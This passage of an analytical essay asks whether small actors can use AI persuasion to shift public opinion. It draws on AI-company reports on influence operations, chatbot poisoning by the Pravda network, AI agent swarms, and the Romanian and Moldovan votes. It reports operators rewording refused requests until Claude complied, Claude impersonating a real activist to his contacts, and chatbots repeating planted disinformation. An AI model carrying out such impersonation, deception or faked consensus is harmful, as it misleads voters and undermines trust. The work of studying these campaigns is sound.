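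OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, that published an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. Investigators sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and most of those posts got few views.

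Their Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The investigators linked about a dozen channels, aimed at five countries, to the operation. Suppose each channel had 20,000 followers, nobody followed more than one, and every follower lived in the imaginary country of 50 million. If every follower then had a full AI conversation, the country's average opinion would move by about 0.06 points.

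OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns of probable Chinese origin. In one, people posing as ordinary Americans complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. This is a real worry in the United States, so the public was receptive, but OpenAI found no evidence that the posts spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

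These results have changed little since OpenAI's first report of this kind in 2024. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said then that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024).

The record is biased towards failures, however. AI companies see an operation while someone is preparing it, often stop it early, and lose sight of it once the content is on other platforms. They also can't see what people do with models on their own computers, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. A highly skilled operation would be the least likely to appear in the companies' reports. The reports give good reason to doubt that large output brings a large audience, but they can't rule out a successful campaign that nobody noticed.

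### Borrowing an audience

A small actor with no audience could try to place its claims where people already look for information. Chatbots are an obvious target because hundreds of millions of people use them every week. Chen and colleagues warn that anyone who gained control of the AI systems people consult about politics could persuade them on a mass scale.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, may be trying to influence chatbots that it does not control. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, and researchers suspect that it writes for the programs that collect text for AI models and search tools. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

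Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got much lower figures from four chatbots. 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on questions where better sources were scarce. The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. A small actor may therefore be able to influence what chatbots tell people about an obscure subject, but would find it much harder on one that major news outlets cover every day. Neither test measured whether users believed the answers.

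Another method is to fake agreement among many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom (*Science*, January 2026), describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, join online communities and coordinate what they say. Members of a community might then adopt an opinion because everyone around them seemed to hold it. A swarm could take part in thousands of small conversations, so it would not need one large audience. The paper warns about what is becoming possible and does not report an experiment in which a swarm changed a population's opinion.

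Faked agreement among sources should be taken seriously because real agreement can change many people's beliefs quickly. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that mass persuasion is usually very hard. But they point out that people quickly accepted that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and that Queen Elizabeth II had died, largely because sources they trusted all reported these events. A swarm would try to imitate that agreement. Some of the Russian state-media workers in Anthropic's report were already doing something similar by hand, passing one story through several outlets so that it seemed independently confirmed.

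An operation can also exploit people's trust in a friend by impersonating him. Users whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. This could be far more effective than a message from a stranger, but the operators needed a suitable person to copy and access to the people who knew him. They sent one false news story to just over 30 contacts. To reach millions this way, they would have to impersonate many thousands of people without a victim warning the others.

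### The Romanian election of 2024

The strongest recent example of a sudden rise through social media is from Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been well behind the leaders in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. Romanian intelligence documents described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted him, and one supporter who had paid TikTok users $381,000. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off.

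The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged him with offences against the constitutional order and described a wider Russian disinformation campaign. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. This evidence doesn't show how many people would have voted differently without the TikTok campaign, or that persuasive AI played a large part. The known methods were mostly paid influencers and coordinated accounts.

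The election suggests that a recommendation algorithm can give a little-known candidate a national audience within weeks. But Georgescu was a Romanian politician talking to voters who were already angry with the main parties. After the authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, another hard-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41%, then lost the run-off to the centrist Nicușor Dan. Much of the demand for such a candidate evidently existed without the 2024 campaign.

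Any foreign sponsor therefore failed to make Georgescu president, but may have been satisfied if the aim was to make Romanians distrust their elections. A small actor can disrupt a country more easily than it can persuade that country to adopt a particular policy, because the discovery of a campaign can be enough to cause disruption.

### Cheap persuasion for everyone

Those who expect AI to help small actors argue that it lowers the cost of labour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and widely available persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Covert actors also save money on labour. Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who ran an automated fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. His videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign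 that they had spread to a wider audience.

AI companies may not do much to stop a small actor either. In the first survey by Chen and colleagues, in August 2025, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. Those were ordinary political arguments, and companies have more reason to block fake identities and invented news. In the operations that Anthropic reported, Claude refused some requests, but several operators reworded them and carried on.

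Simon and Altay, by contrast, argue that money, access to an audience and existing loyalties will still matter more than AI. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 American presidential election, and total spending on that year's elections exceeded $15 billion. Even spending on this scale seems to change few votes.

One experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The advertisements, about 1.3 billion in total, had only a minimal effect. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

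Repeating a claim may not help a foreign actor persuade people. People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* reports that this effect disappears when they distrust the source. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. A foreign actor may face the same distrust if it admits where it comes from, and it risks exposure if it doesn't.

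The 2024 elections also gave the sceptics some support. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in countries including Britain and France, according to Calvet-Bademunt, who writes on free speech and AI. In New Hampshire, however, up to 20,000 voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting.

Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from advertising, mainly in the United States, where voters hear about the main candidates for months. AI conversations shift opinion more than advertisements do, and the effects are larger on subjects people have thought less about. The sceptics' evidence is therefore weaker for a technical referendum or a local election. Their point about attention is stronger, and Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept it.

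Cheaper persuasion helps a small group less than either side's examples might suggest. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion tenfold for the group, it does the same for the government and parties the group opposes. Those opponents also have membership lists, well-known speakers and airtime, none of which AI makes ten times cheaper. A small actor's best opportunity is therefore a subject that larger actors are ignoring, and it may lose that opportunity once they notice its success.

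Platforms are another obstacle because they decide which posts to recommend, which accounts to remove and whether users must prove who they are. Operators can evade some of these controls. The Turkish firm's software, for instance, made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. Better AI would help both sides, but the platform would still be in the stronger position because it can change its rules at any time and sees the activity of all the accounts together.

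A small company that runs a popular AI assistant could reach people without interrupting them, because they would come to it with questions every day. They would encounter political content while looking for something else, like the Croats who tuned in to Serbian radio for the non-political programmes. But if the assistant became popular enough to sway whole countries, the company would no longer be a small actor, and governments would have strong reasons to watch it.

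### Open and closed networks

Two states with equally good AI persuaders may have very unequal access to each other's people. Most open societies let foreigners post on the same platforms as citizens. China blocks most large foreign platforms, requires users of domestic ones to register their identities, and can order companies to remove posts it dislikes.

In the operations above, people in China and Russia used software that disguised their location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in either country, and then posted on American platforms. An American group that wanted to start a debate in China would need accounts on Chinese platforms, and censors could delete the whole discussion.

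A small actor that gets past a country's censorship must also get people to read what it offers. From 2015, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship for 18 months. Nearly half didn't use them, and those who did rarely looked at blocked foreign news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged students to read it, many kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

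A superhuman persuader might supply that encouragement if it could reach them. The Iranian exiles used satellite television, shortwave radio and Telegram to reach people inside Iran, so control is never complete. Each of these routes takes equipment, contacts or listeners willing to risk arrest, which favours a state or a well-organised movement over a small actor.

Open societies can block some of the channels that foreign actors use to reach their citizens. The European Union banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. Blocking a thousand accounts that look like citizens is harder than blocking a named broadcaster, and a government that tried too hard would silence real citizens too. This is less of a problem for a closed state, which already accepts silencing citizens to keep control.

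### When a small shift is enough

A campaign can change the result of a very close vote without changing average national opinion much. In October 2024, Moldovans voted on whether to put the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. The proposal passed with 50.35% of the vote, a majority of about 10,500 out of nearly 1.5 million votes. It would have failed if about 5,300 people had voted No instead of Yes.

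If one AI conversation in 20 changed a vote, that would have taken about 106,000 conversations, or 7% of the voters; at one in 50, about 265,000, or 18%. Both rates are guesses, since the experiments mainly measured opinions rather than votes, but either number is far more manageable than 26 million. Small countries are easier targets because the number of conversations needed grows with the population.

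Before the referendum, Moldovan police also accused a pro-Russian network of bribing more than 130,000 people. The proposal still passed, so even paying voters directly did not guarantee the result.

Even fewer votes can decide an election with many candidates. In the annulled first round in Romania, fewer than 3,000 of more than nine million votes separated second place from third, and only the top two candidates would have gone to the run-off.

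It is hard to know in advance which votes will be this close. Suppose a small actor can switch one voter in a thousand from one side to the other, changing the lead by 0.2 percentage points. If final leads were spread evenly between 10 points for one side and 10 points for the other, the actor would change the winner in about one election in a hundred. Polls would help it pick better targets, but they are often wrong by several points. A large power would have the resources to try in many countries and wait for a lucky result, but an actor that cared about one particular vote would usually fail.

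Changing the result of a vote may not change policy. A new government can drop a promise, a court can annul the vote, and other countries can refuse to cooperate. A small actor may find it more efficient to persuade officials directly than to persuade the public. Talking to 100 officials for 14 minutes each would take less than 24 hours in total.

The UAE-linked operator combined the two approaches. Besides running its 300 fake influencers, it compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached the people they were meant for.
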